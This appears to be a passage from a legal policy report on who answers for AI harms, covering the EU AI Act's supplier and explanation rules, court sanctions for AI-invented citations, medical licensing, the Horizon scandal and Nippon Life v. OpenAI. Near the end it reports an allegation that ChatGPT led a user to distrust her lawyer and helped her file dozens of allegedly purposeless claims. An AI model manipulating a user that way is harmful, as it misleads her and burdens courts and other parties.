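Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the employer. The right applies when a deployer relies on a high-risk system from Annex III for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. It might disclose, for example, that the system scored the applicant's qualifications as incomplete. The Act gives the applicant no such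 right against the vendor or developer, so the explanation may be limited to what the employer knows. The patient in the clinic case has no right to an explanation under Article 86, because the dosing assistant is high-risk as a medical device, not as a use listed in Annex III.

An applicant rejected today has a weaker claim to an explanation. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay covers only Chapter III, which does not contain Articles 85 and 86. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so an employer could argue that no hiring system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. If the system qualifies for the exemption for older designs, the applicant may have no right to an explanation after that date either.

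None of these routes compensates the applicant for the lost income. Any fines the AI Office collects over the systems it supervises go into the EU budget. To recover that income, the applicant must bring a claim under another law, such as discrimination law, using the explanation or whatever an authority makes public as evidence.

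## Suppliers of tools, data and services under the AI Act

The vendor and the model developer are both providers under the AI Act, but the firm that runs the drug interaction tool may not be one, and the labelling firm almost certainly isn't. Article 25(4), the Act's main provision on such firms, requires them to agree in writing to help the provider of a high-risk system comply. It applies from the same dates as the other high-risk rules, so no authority can enforce it before December 2027.

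### What a supplier has to agree to

Article 25(4) covers any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for use in a high-risk system. The European Union added "AI model" in 2026, so the rule now plainly includes the model's developer. The supplier and the vendor must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the vendor needs to comply fully with the Act. They must base these terms on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a supplier presumably does not have to invent a new way of testing its product.

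The Act does not list the information. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes categories that match the provider's own duties. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. In the clinic case, Schnurr's categories might lead to terms like these:

| The vendor's duty | What the tool supplier might agree to do |
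| --- | --- |
| Manage the system's risks | Name the drugs and patient groups that the database covers poorly |
| Achieve appropriate accuracy | Share its test results and explain how it ran the tests |
| Keep logs | Hand over its own record of the assistant's queries if the vendor suspects a fault |
| Monitor the system after sale | Tell the vendor about changes to the database |
| Report and investigate serious incidents | Pass on reports of harm from other systems that use the database |

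The agreement's terms on logs and incidents could matter most after an overdose. The vendor must keep logs only if they are under its control, and Schnurr points out that it typically cannot see the logs of a service it reaches over the internet. The Act's rule on serious incidents requires the vendor to investigate but does not require suppliers to help. If the agreement doesn't cover access to logs and help with investigations, the vendor may never learn what the database returned on the day of the overdose.

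Schnurr argues that a supplier may refuse a request unrelated to a specific duty of the provider, and that the provider can reasonably ask for more when an input affects the system's risks more. The dosing vendor could therefore ask much more of the supplier of its interaction database than of the company that hosts its help pages.

Under Recital 88, suppliers should help vendors without compromising their own trade secrets or intellectual property. But Article 25's protection for trade secrets, which artificialintelligenceact.eu prints as paragraph 5, applies to paragraphs 2 and 3 and not to paragraph 4. This looks like a numbering mistake, since paragraph 3 is about product manufacturers and does not require anyone to share information. Schnurr suggests sending the most sensitive material to an authority or a trusted third party instead of the vendor, but concedes that Article 25(4) has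 no separate legal basis for this.

### Open-source inputs and missing templates

The rule does not apply to suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. If volunteers maintain the interaction database under such a licence, they have no obligations to the vendor under Article 25(4), and the vendor has to find the gaps in the database on its own.

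This exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A developer that publishes such a model openly may be free of the separate duty to document it for vendors, but it still needs a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system. It is hard to see how that would work if the provider simply downloaded the model. The licence is arguably a written agreement, but open licences usually promise no help. A narrower open model, such as one that only reads handwriting on prescriptions, is probably exempt as a component. The legislators would have had little reason to exclude general-purpose models from the exemption unless they thought of models as components.

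Schnurr doubts that the open-source exemption covers the many websites that software can query for free, because they do not let anyone copy or change their code.

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, but it does not appear to have done so yet. In June 2026, Schnurr treated them as still to come. The Commission also plans guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Until then, companies can borrow from private templates such as SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), drafted by a group of technology lawyers. The existing EU model clauses for public bodies that buy AI are for a different kind of contract. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, complains that their commentary gives buyers little help in fitting the clauses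 into a full contract.

The parties also have few technical standards to refer to. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management; the others were still in development. If a vendor and a supplier disagree about the state of the art, they will therefore have little to settle it with.

### Who can receive a fine

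Article 99 sets three maximum fines, each a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover:

- €35 million or 7% for practices that the Act prohibits
- €15 million or 3% for breaking the duties listed in Article 99(4)
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information

Large companies can be fined up to the higher figure, and small or medium-sized companies up to the lower one. For the second and third fines, the 2026 amendments extend the lower limit to small mid-caps, EU law's term for slightly larger firms.

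The 2024 version of Article 99(4) did not mention Article 25, so any penalty for breaking Article 25(4) depended on national law. The amended version lists the "obligations of providers and operators pursuant to Article 25(2) and (4)". An authority will therefore be able to fine the vendor for never making an agreement with the tool supplier. If the vendor is a small company with a turnover of €4 million, the fine cannot exceed €120,000, which is 3% of its turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million.

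Whether an authority can fine a company that is only a supplier is unsettled. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, the Act defines an *operator* as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes this as a category for all the primary actors in the AI ecosystem, but a data-labelling firm fits none of the listed roles. The 2026 amendments did not change the definition. Article 2, which lists the parties to whom the Act applies, does not mention suppliers either.

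An authority that wanted to fine a supplier would point to the words "and operators". It would argue that every provider is an operator, so the words must cover someone else, and the only other party to an agreement under Article 25(4) is the supplier. But the same line also covers Article 25(2), which concerns a company that is no longer the provider because its customer has taken over that role, and the drafters may have added "operators" for that company. The supplier could also argue that a penalty needs a clear legal basis and that the Act's definition of "operator" leaves suppliers out. The supplier seems to have the better argument, although an authority could reply that it makes little sense to place a duty on both parties if nobody can enforce it against one of them.

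Suppliers can also be operators because they are providers of their own models or systems. The developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. If the interaction tool is itself an AI system that the supplier sells under its own name, the supplier is the provider of that system, even if the tool is not high-risk.

| Firm | Is it an operator? | Could an authority fine it under Article 25(4)? |
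| --- | --- | --- |
| System vendor | Yes, as provider of the system | Yes |
| Model developer | Yes, as provider of the model | Probably, though it may dispute which authority has the power |
| Supplier of a tool that uses AI | Probably, as provider of the tool | Probably |
| Supplier of an ordinary database | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Labelling firm | Probably not | Doubtful |

Article 25 is one of the rules on high-risk systems, which national authorities normally enforce. To contest a national authority's power to enforce it, the developer would argue that only the Commission supervises general-purpose models.

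The AI Office can fine the provider of a system it supervises for breaking any applicable provision, even one that Article 99(4) does not list. This power would matter if the developer had built the screening system itself, but it does not extend to an outside firm that runs the licence-checking tool.

### Other ways to make a supplier cooperate

National law might fill the gap. Article 99(1) requires each member state to set penalties for "any infringement of this Regulation by operators", and the amended version specifies that they may include fines. This wording again covers only operators, but it does not clearly prevent a country from penalising other suppliers under its own law. Member states' general duty to enforce EU law effectively gives them some reason to do so. A labelling firm could then be penalised in one member state but not in another.

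A vendor can also put pressure on suppliers by buying only from those that will sign an agreement. The risk of a fine gives it good reason to do so, and Schnurr expects this to encourage agreements. This pressure should work well between firms of similar size, but it is less likely to work for a small vendor that needs a particular developer's model, because the developer can refuse to negotiate and lose almost nothing. Schnurr also warns that suppliers may stop serving high-risk providers if the duty seems uncertain or excessive. A vendor with no alternative supplier might then have to abandon its product.

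Once the two firms have an agreement, the vendor can sue for breach, subject to any cap on liability in the supplier's terms. If the supplier refuses to sign, the vendor has no contract to enforce. The vendor could try to rely on the Act, which, unlike the Product Liability Directive, binds companies directly. But Article 25(4) leaves the content of the agreement to the parties, and a court may be unwilling to write it for them.

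The harmed person is not a party to the agreement and cannot sue under it, but the agreement could still be useful evidence. The patient could obtain it through disclosure after suing under the Directive. In the hiring case, an equality body could probably obtain it through the market surveillance authority, which would give the applicant a way to learn who supplied the licence-checking tool, even though the employer has never heard of the firm.

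### Direct agreements or a chain of them

Schnurr describes three supply chains in which a provider would struggle to make all these agreements:

- **A system built on another system.** A vendor builds its product on a general-purpose assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's model. The vendor deals with Microsoft and may have no contract with OpenAI.
- **A model from a cloud company.** The vendor rents a model through a cloud service and fine-tunes it there, perhaps with data from another firm. Its only contract may be with the cloud company. Some of these inputs stay the same for years, while others change constantly.
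- **A team of AI agents.** One system coordinates several agents, each with its own model, and they call outside services as they work. Schnurr's example is a financial adviser made up of agents for data analysis, trading analysis, executing trades and evaluating risk. The agents can behave differently together than they would alone, so information about each model may not reveal the risk of the whole.

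Every supplier could give information to the vendor directly, or each firm could collect it from its own suppliers and pass it to its customer. Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the provider and its suppliers, which suggests the first approach. Schnurr favours the second, and finds some support in recital 88, which refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". A vendor that builds on Copilot has arguably incorporated Copilot, while Microsoft incorporated the model.

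Schnurr then proposes limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. A supplier could also rule out high-risk uses in its terms, unless it knew about such a use and had accepted it, or had advertised its product for that purpose.

One argument for this limit is that a vendor cannot sign an agreement with a firm it cannot identify, or prepare for duties that arise from a use it does not know about. The other is that wider duties would be disproportionate, because almost any digital service could end up inside a high-risk system. If every search engine and weather service had to prepare for requests from high-risk providers, rules meant for medical devices and hiring would spread to much of the digital economy.

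The drawback of this limit is that it excludes suppliers further up the chain. If the dosing vendor buys a finished dataset from a data company, and that company hired the labelling firm, only the data company owes the vendor anything under Article 25(4). The vendor learns how the workers labelled kidney patients only if the data company has a contractual right to ask the labelling firm and uses it. Schnurr acknowledges that the Act provides little detail about these earlier links and asks for guidance on them. The limit could also encourage suppliers to avoid the duty by selling through an intermediary, and give them a reason not to ask what their customers' customers are building.

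CERRE's series received support or input from several of its members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Large suppliers of general digital services would gain from a narrow duty, but the practical problem exists regardless of that interest.

The proposal has a weakness as a reading of the present law, because the amended Article 25, which the EU adopted in July 2026, does not require a direct contract. Paragraph 2 lets the first provider of a system rule out high-risk uses, but paragraph 4 gives suppliers no similar option. The legislators rewrote both paragraphs in the same regulation, so the difference may well be deliberate. The Commission could still adopt something like Schnurr's limit in its guidelines, although guidelines cannot change the Act.

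### A drug tool that the assistant finds for itself

If the vendor subscribes to one interaction database and connects the assistant to it, Article 25(4) applies under any interpretation. The agreement might require the supplier to add new safety warnings within a week and to tell the vendor about any delay. The vendor could then prove that a missing warning was a breach, and perhaps could have noticed it before the overdose.

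Now suppose the assistant searches the internet for a drug interaction checker each time a doctor drafts a prescription. The vendor's connection with the website's owner may last less than a second, and the vendor does not know in advance which website the assistant will choose. The owner is unaware that its service has become part of a medical device.

The assistant stays within the Act even though an agent makes the choice. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk explains that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to include agents, although agents are not a separate category. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems also cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. If the final version keeps this, the vendor could not avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the assistant into several agents.

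Article 25(4) covers tools and services "used or integrated" in a high-risk system, and the assistant uses the website. Read literally, it therefore requires a written agreement with the owner of every website the assistant might consult, which Schnurr considers infeasible. The website's standard terms of use might count as a written agreement, but they are unlikely to specify what a medical device maker needs to know. Under Schnurr's proposal, the owner would have no obligations because it has no contract with the vendor about the assistant.

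That result seems fair to the owner, but it should not excuse the vendor. The vendor chose to let the assistant search freely when it could have restricted the assistant to a list of databases whose suppliers had signed agreements. An authority could reasonably read Article 25(4) as requiring such a list for a system that calculates doses. The assistant would lose some useful sources, and a small vendor might afford only one or two subscriptions, but somebody would have checked the database before a patient's safety depended on it.

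The rule fits badly if the clinic itself connects a database that the vendor has never approved. The supplier's contract is with the clinic, and the vendor has not incorporated the database into its system, so the vendor and supplier would have little reason to think they needed an agreement with each other.

### The labelling subcontractor

Labelling is a service, but the workers finish labelling before the assistant goes on sale, so the labelling firm might argue that its service is not used "in" the system. Recital 88 makes that argument difficult because it includes model training among the purposes of suppliers' inputs. Schnurr also assumes that Article 25(4) requires data suppliers to provide information.

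The vendor has its own duty to train the assistant on data that is relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, so it has good reason to ask the labelling firm what instructions the workers received, how the firm checked their work and how many records involved kidney disease. If the vendor learns that nobody with medical training checked those records, it can have them rechecked before any patient receives a dose.

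In the clinic case, the vendor hired the labelling firm directly, so the firm owes it this information even under Schnurr's narrower rule. The firm would not owe it under that rule if the vendor had hired a data company that then hired the firm. On a marketplace such as Mechanical Turk, hundreds of people may each label a few records, and a literal reading of Article 25(4) might require the vendor to make an agreement with every one of them. Treating the marketplace as the supplier would be more sensible, but a marketplace that only introduces workers to customers may have very little information about the labels.

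If the labels are wrong, an authority can fine the vendor for using poor data. It probably cannot fine the labelling firm, particularly if the firm is outside the EU, so the vendor would have to recover what it can under the contract. A written record of the instructions could help either firm in that dispute. For example, if the vendor had told the workers to ignore kidney function, the labelling firm would use the agreement in court to show that the vendor gave that instruction.

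## Professional discipline and the people it cannot reach

A regulator that disciplines doctors or lawyers can act without identifying a defective product, a provider or a written agreement between suppliers, but it can discipline only people who hold a licence. In the clinic case, that includes the doctor who signed the prescription, but probably not the engineers who trained the model or the workers who labelled the data.

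### What a licence adds

The law reserves certain work for licensed people, who accept duties that neither a contract nor an employer's instructions can remove. A lawyer may let a trainee or a machine draft a court document but is still personally responsible for what is in it. If the lawyer neglects this duty, the regulator can act against the licence without showing that anyone suffered a loss, so it can discipline a lawyer for an invented citation even if the other side notices it before it does any harm.

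Besides professional discipline, the same mistake can lead to court sanctions or a malpractice suit. A court can punish lawyers for misusing its procedures, for example by making them pay the other side's costs. It can do so within weeks, but it usually leaves decisions about their licences to the regulator. A client or patient can sue for malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. The claimant must prove a loss, and this is the only one of the three proceedings whose main purpose is to compensate the person who suffered it.

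### Lawyers and invented citations

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary body whose model rules most states have adopted in some form, applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Under the opinion, lawyers must reasonably understand what a particular tool can and cannot do, but they need not become experts. How much of its output they must check depends on the tool and the task. A tool built for legal work may need less checking if the lawyer has had good experience with it, but lawyers must still review anything they file in court, including the citations.

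Two of the model rules extend responsibility beyond the lawyer who typed the prompt. Under Rule 5.1, a firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers follow the rules, and a supervisor who learns of a violation in time to limit the damage but does nothing is also responsible for it. Rule 5.3 creates similar duties for nonlawyers' help. Its official comment covers outside services, such as a company that stores a firm's documents, and Opinion 512 applies the same approach to AI vendors. A firm that chooses an unreliable tool without looking into it may therefore break Rule 5.3, but the vendor does not, because the rules bind only lawyers.

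The High Court of Justice in England took a similar position in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which it heard together with another case. It held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, just as they would check a trainee's work.

In one case, a barrister still in training cited five non-existent cases for a man seeking housing. She denied using AI but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it, and the court never established where the cases came from. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The High Court decided against contempt proceedings, partly because the people who trained and supervised her might share the blame, but it referred her to the barristers' regulator and asked for her supervision to be examined. It also referred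 the law centre's solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) because he had responded inadequately when the other side told him the cases did not exist. The court found that the paralegal who had passed messages between them was blameless, and noted that paralegals are generally not subject to the same regulation.

The other case was an £89.4 million claim against a bank. The claimant did his own legal research, using publicly available AI tools among other sources, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. The court referred the solicitor to the SRA. The client, who had produced the errors, apologised, but he held no professional licence, so no regulator could discipline him.

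American courts have handled such mistakes differently. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), a federal case in Los Angeles, a lawyer used three AI tools, CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google's Gemini, to prepare an outline. He sent it to lawyers at a second firm, who put the material into their brief without knowing that AI had helped to write it. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong. A retired judge appointed by the court to handle disputes over evidence noticed two of them. The lawyers removed those two and resubmitted the brief with at least half a dozen AI errors still in it. The retired judge rejected the brief, refused the client's request for more disclosure and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them. But he called the affair "a collective debacle" and sanctioned none of the lawyers individually.

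In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the judge sanctioned three lawyers but released their firm, Butler Snow. According to the *Sanctions Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025), a partner at the firm asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine motions and added the results without checking them. A colleague signed and filed the motions. The head of their group allowed his own name to appear on both without checking the citations. The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case, referred them to the Alabama State Bar and required them to send her order to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their other pending cases. She released the firm because it had warned its lawyers about AI since 2023 and required them to get permission before using it for research.

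The judge had some difficulty finding a rule that the lawyers had broken. The federal rule on signing court papers exempts motions of this kind, and Alabama's rule on honesty towards a court covers only knowing falsehoods. She therefore relied on the court's inherent power over the lawyers who appear before it.

None of these decisions imposed anything on the companies that made the tools. Only *Johnson* identifies which tool produced the false citations. In *Lacey*, the lawyer said it was unclear whether one of the three tools had returned bad information or he had miscopied his notes.

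Court cases involving material invented by AI, usually false citations, are now common. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of decisions in these cases. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). The database leaves out false citations that no court has discussed, so the true number must be higher.

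The Alabama judge thought that fines and embarrassment could not be working if there were so many cases to cite. The number of cases is weak evidence that these penalties fail, because lawyers now use AI more and their opponents know to look for errors. Professional discipline also cannot deter people who represent themselves. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that two studies found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by self-represented litigants.

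### The doctor who signed

American doctors have similar guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license them. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) states that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. A doctor who follows a recommendation without being able to explain why may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well, and a doctor who departs from one should record the reason. The statement does not bind the boards, but a doctor facing a complaint could expect questions about these points.

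Texas has since put part of this approach into law. Under Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners who use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment must tell patients they are using it and review the records it creates according to the Texas Medical Board's standards.

If the clinic case happened in the United States, a medical board would ask why the doctor thought the dose was right. It would not be enough to answer that the assistant suggested it, especially if the assistant had written milligrams instead of micrograms. If the interaction database lacked a recent warning that few doctors had heard of, the doctor might have a good answer, and the complaint would then fail. The board would have no power to ask the database's supplier why the warning was missing. Each EU country disciplines doctors under its own rules, but its professional bodies also have authority over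 doctors and not over software companies.

Professional boards can sometimes discipline licensed people who never meet the patient. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeal court let the state's medical board investigate a doctor who worked for a health insurer and had refused to approve a patient's gallbladder surgery. The court considered this a medical decision, even though he was not treating the patient. By analogy, a board might be able to investigate a doctor who approved the assistant's dosing rules for the vendor, or a medical director who left the clinic's doctors no time to check drafts. The analogy is weaker for the vendor's doctor, who made no decision about this particular patient. The board could not discipline a manager without a medical licence who made the same scheduling decision as the medical director.

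The hiring case may also involve a licensed person, though this would be unusual. In Britain, for example, occupational psychologists must register with a regulator. If one had designed the screening system's scoring without testing the cut-off, the rejected applicant could complain to the regulator about that psychologist.

### Whether disciplining the signatory is enough

A reasonable argument for disciplining only the professional is that they see the output before it can do any harm and can refuse to use a tool that makes too many mistakes. If enough professionals refused, the vendor would lose sales and have to improve the tool or find better suppliers. Regulators would then never need to trace mistakes through the supply chain, because the vendor would do it.

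The argument works best for invented citations, because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes and the official record settles whether it exists. Looking up every case would catch the invented ones however often the tool makes mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found AI legal research tools gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better, but at error rates near those, the ABA's suggestion that legal tools may need less checking looks risky.

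Prescriptions are harder to check. A doctor who knows the drug should notice a dose a thousand times too high, but may have to redo the calculation to notice that a kidney patient's dose is 20% too high. The doctor also needs a second database to find a missing interaction warning. If the doctor has to do all this for every draft, the assistant saves no time and the clinic has little reason to buy it.

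People also check less well when a machine has already given them an answer, a tendency that psychologists call *automation bias*. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. The experiment was small and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on them, but they were doing work they had trained for. The threat of discipline might make professionals more careful, but it cannot make a plausible wrong answer easy to recognise.

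The professional's freedom to refuse a tool is also often limited. A clinic's managers may choose the assistant and expect every doctor to use it. Even refusing a tool does not always keep its output away. The second firm in *Lacey* had blocked its lawyers' access to such tools unless they had completed special training, but the false citations arrived by email from a colleague outside the firm.

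Also, lost sales put pressure on the company at fault only if someone knows what went wrong. The labelling firm learns nothing when a doctor stops using the assistant, and a law firm that cannot tell which of three tools produced a fictitious case does not know which subscription to cancel.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can end up taking the blame for events they had little control over. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. She developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the confusing systems they were trying to understand.

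A later example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was not simply a scapegoat, because American accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the boredom of watching a car drive itself, both of which the company could have corrected before the crash.

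Defenders of discipline can reply that a profession can hold more people responsible than the person who signs. Rule 5.1 covers managers, and in *Ayinde* the High Court warned that in future cases it would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had done enough to prevent such mistakes. They can add that a patient can still sue the vendor when the doctor is disciplined. That is broadly true under the EU's Product Liability Directive, but less reliably so in the United States, where the learned intermediary doctrine may protect a vendor that warned the doctor.

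The personal duty seems worth keeping, because without it each person could assume that somebody else had checked. But it works well only when the signatory can find the error with reasonable effort and has the time and freedom to act on it. In the clinic case, disciplining the doctor for the faulty kidney labels would punish the person least able to correct them.

### The Post Office and Fujitsu

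Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran for Britain's Post Office, is a clear recent example of licensed and unlicensed people contributing to the same harm, although it was ordinary software rather than AI. Independent sub-postmasters ran most branches under contracts with the Post Office and had no contract with Fujitsu. From 1999, Horizon reported shortfalls in their accounts that were often not real. The Post Office made many sub-postmasters cover the shortfalls and prosecuted hundreds for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in total, including those charged by other prosecutors.

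The High Court ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

The solicitors who worked on the prosecutions had professional duties to the court as well as to the Post Office. Prosecutors must disclose material that could help the defence, which could include known bugs in the system that produced the prosecution's evidence. The solicitors also had a regulator, the SRA, with the power to end their careers. In late 2024 it had more than 20 investigations open into solicitors and firms that had acted for the Post Office. Some of the events were by then two decades old, and the prospect of discipline had not prevented the harm.

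Fujitsu's engineers had no equivalent. They kept records of known errors, and some could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. Yet nobody in Britain needs a licence to build or maintain an accounting system. BCS, the professional body for computing, has a code of conduct and can expel members, but membership is voluntary and an expelled member can carry on working.

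An engineer's evidence helped convict Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress who went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that the engineer had breached his duties as an expert witness by not disclosing bugs he knew about. The engineer later told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained those duties to him. A regulated profession would probably have taught him those duties, although the lawyers were also responsible for making sure he understood them.

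The engineers could still be prosecuted under ordinary criminal law. The judge in the 2019 case passed his concerns about evidence from Fujitsu employees to the Director of Public Prosecutions, and the police have been investigating possible perjury and perverting the course of justice. Those offences concern what people told the courts, so an engineer who left a bug uncorrected and never gave evidence would have committed neither. The inquiry could make engineers answer questions in public but had no power to punish them.

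Fujitsu owed contractual duties to the Post Office, which was unlikely to enforce them while it insisted that Horizon worked. The 555 claimants in the main civil case sued the Post Office, not Fujitsu. In 2024 the head of Fujitsu's European business told members of Parliament that the company had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation. Fujitsu wanted to wait for the inquiry's findings before settling the amount, and taxpayers had meanwhile paid more than £1 billion.

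### How AI engineers see later uses of their work

David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Guidelines on responsible AI call for engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm, but many of those interviewed thought such questions were beyond their power or expertise, or not part of their job.

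Widder and Nafus trace much of this to *modularity*, the practice of building software from separate parts whose makers don't need to know about one another. Modularity makes large systems possible because no one could build them if everyone had to understand the whole. But it also encourages each engineer to think that ethical questions belong to someone earlier or later in the chain. An engineer who builds a general model considers its use the customer's concern, while the customer's engineer considers the model the developer's concern. Work on preventing harm may then fall to staff with little status, or happen only if a customer asks for it.

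The interviews with 27 people cannot show how common these attitudes are in the industry, but they help explain why a code of ethics would probably change little by itself. Widder and Nafus object that checklists assume one person can see and control the whole system. They would rather have engineers take responsibility for their working relationships, such as those with the team that supplies their data or the firm that receives their model.

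In the clinic case, this would require fairly little of the developer's engineers. They can find out whether their model confuses micrograms with milligrams and make sure the vendor knows if it does, though they cannot be expected to know how a clinic doses kidney patients.

### Licensing AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma proposes giving such expectations legal force. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), she argues that many bad AI products come from engineers who do not know how to build better ones or whose employers tell them not to. She would require a licence to build commercial AI, with the profession writing technical standards for each field and disciplining its own members. Today, an engineer who refuses to approve a model they think is unsafe may lose the job to someone more willing. Under Sharma's proposal, the engineer could refuse and cite a duty that outranks the employer's instructions.

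In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi asks whether courts should judge AI developers by the customs of competent developers, as they usually judge doctors by the customs of competent doctors. He thinks this would suit the parts of the work on which experts reasonably disagree. For now he favours strict liability, because society does not yet depend on AI as it does on medicine and can accept a rule that discourages some of it. Where experts come to agree on basic standards, ordinary negligence would be enough. Courts could adopt this whole approach without licensing developers, so it supports treating them as professionals more than it supports Sharma's licensing scheme.

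American experience with licensing software engineers is discouraging. The national body that sets engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few needed the licence, because most states let engineers work on their employer's own products without one. An AI licensing law would have to remove that exemption for AI companies, or it would miss nearly everyone who trains a model.

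Sharma's scheme would make that change, but it would still face the problem of many hands. Hundreds of people may work on one model, and a regulator would have to decide which of them answers for the confusion over units. One solution comes from construction, where a licensed engineer signs the plans for a bridge. A named engineer at the developer would certify that the model had passed particular tests and that the company had told its customers about known failures. That duty is narrow enough for a regulator to judge. But a company could have a junior employee with no power to delay a release sign the certificate, a danger Elish would recognise. The scheme would need to let the signatory see every test result and stop the launch.

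Licensing AI engineers would also require agreed standards. A bridge engineer can calculate whether a beam will hold, but AI engineers have no comparable method for deciding whether a general-purpose model is safe enough for every use customers might find. Standards for a single field look more feasible, so licensing might work sooner for the engineers who build dosing software than for those who train the model inside it.

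A licensing board in one country could also do little about engineers in another, unless the law barred companies from selling models that no licensed engineer had approved. The labelling workers would be outside the scheme wherever they lived, because requiring a licence for low-paid piecework would make little sense. The engineer who accepted their labels without checking them would be a fairer person to hold responsible.

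### Practising without a licence

A different strategy is to accuse the AI company of illegally practising a profession. *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in Illinois in March 2026, is among the first such cases against a major developer. Nippon (2026) accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with a contract and abusing the legal process.

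Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability benefits claim in January 2024. About a year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her the settlement ruled this out. According to the complaint, ChatGPT led her to believe that her lawyer was gaslighting her, then helped her to try to reopen the case and to start a new one. National Law Review counts more than 44 filings. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* quotes Nippon's allegation that dozens of them "serve no legitimate legal or procedural purpose". Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

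Nippon was harmed but never used ChatGPT in this dispute, so it had no dealings with the company it is suing. Professional discipline could not help Nippon, because Dela Torre has no licence, the law allows people to represent themselves, and her former lawyer gave her the correct advice.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May. It argued that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely outputs, and that a tool cannot practise law or know enough about a contract to interfere with it (Mealey's *OpenAI*, 2026). It also argued that users are responsible for misusing the tool (Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). The case was still pending on 9 October.

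The argument that ChatGPT is a tool does not fully answer Nippon's claim, because Nippon is suing the company that operates it. A US federal appeal court held in *In re Reynoso* (2007) that a software seller had practised law without a licence, even though its program did the work. The program, offered through a website, asked people about their finances and then completed their bankruptcy forms, choosing which legal exemptions to claim. But that seller had built the program to produce one kind of legal document and had advertised its legal expertise. OpenAI sells a general-purpose assistant, which makes it easier to argue that the user decided to use it as a lawyer.

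Nippon also chose an awkward statute. Kalish points out that Illinois has a law from the mid-1800s against unlicensed individuals practising law, and a 1917 law that forbids corporations to provide legal services. Nippon relied on the older law, though the 1917 one seems the natural choice against OpenAI.

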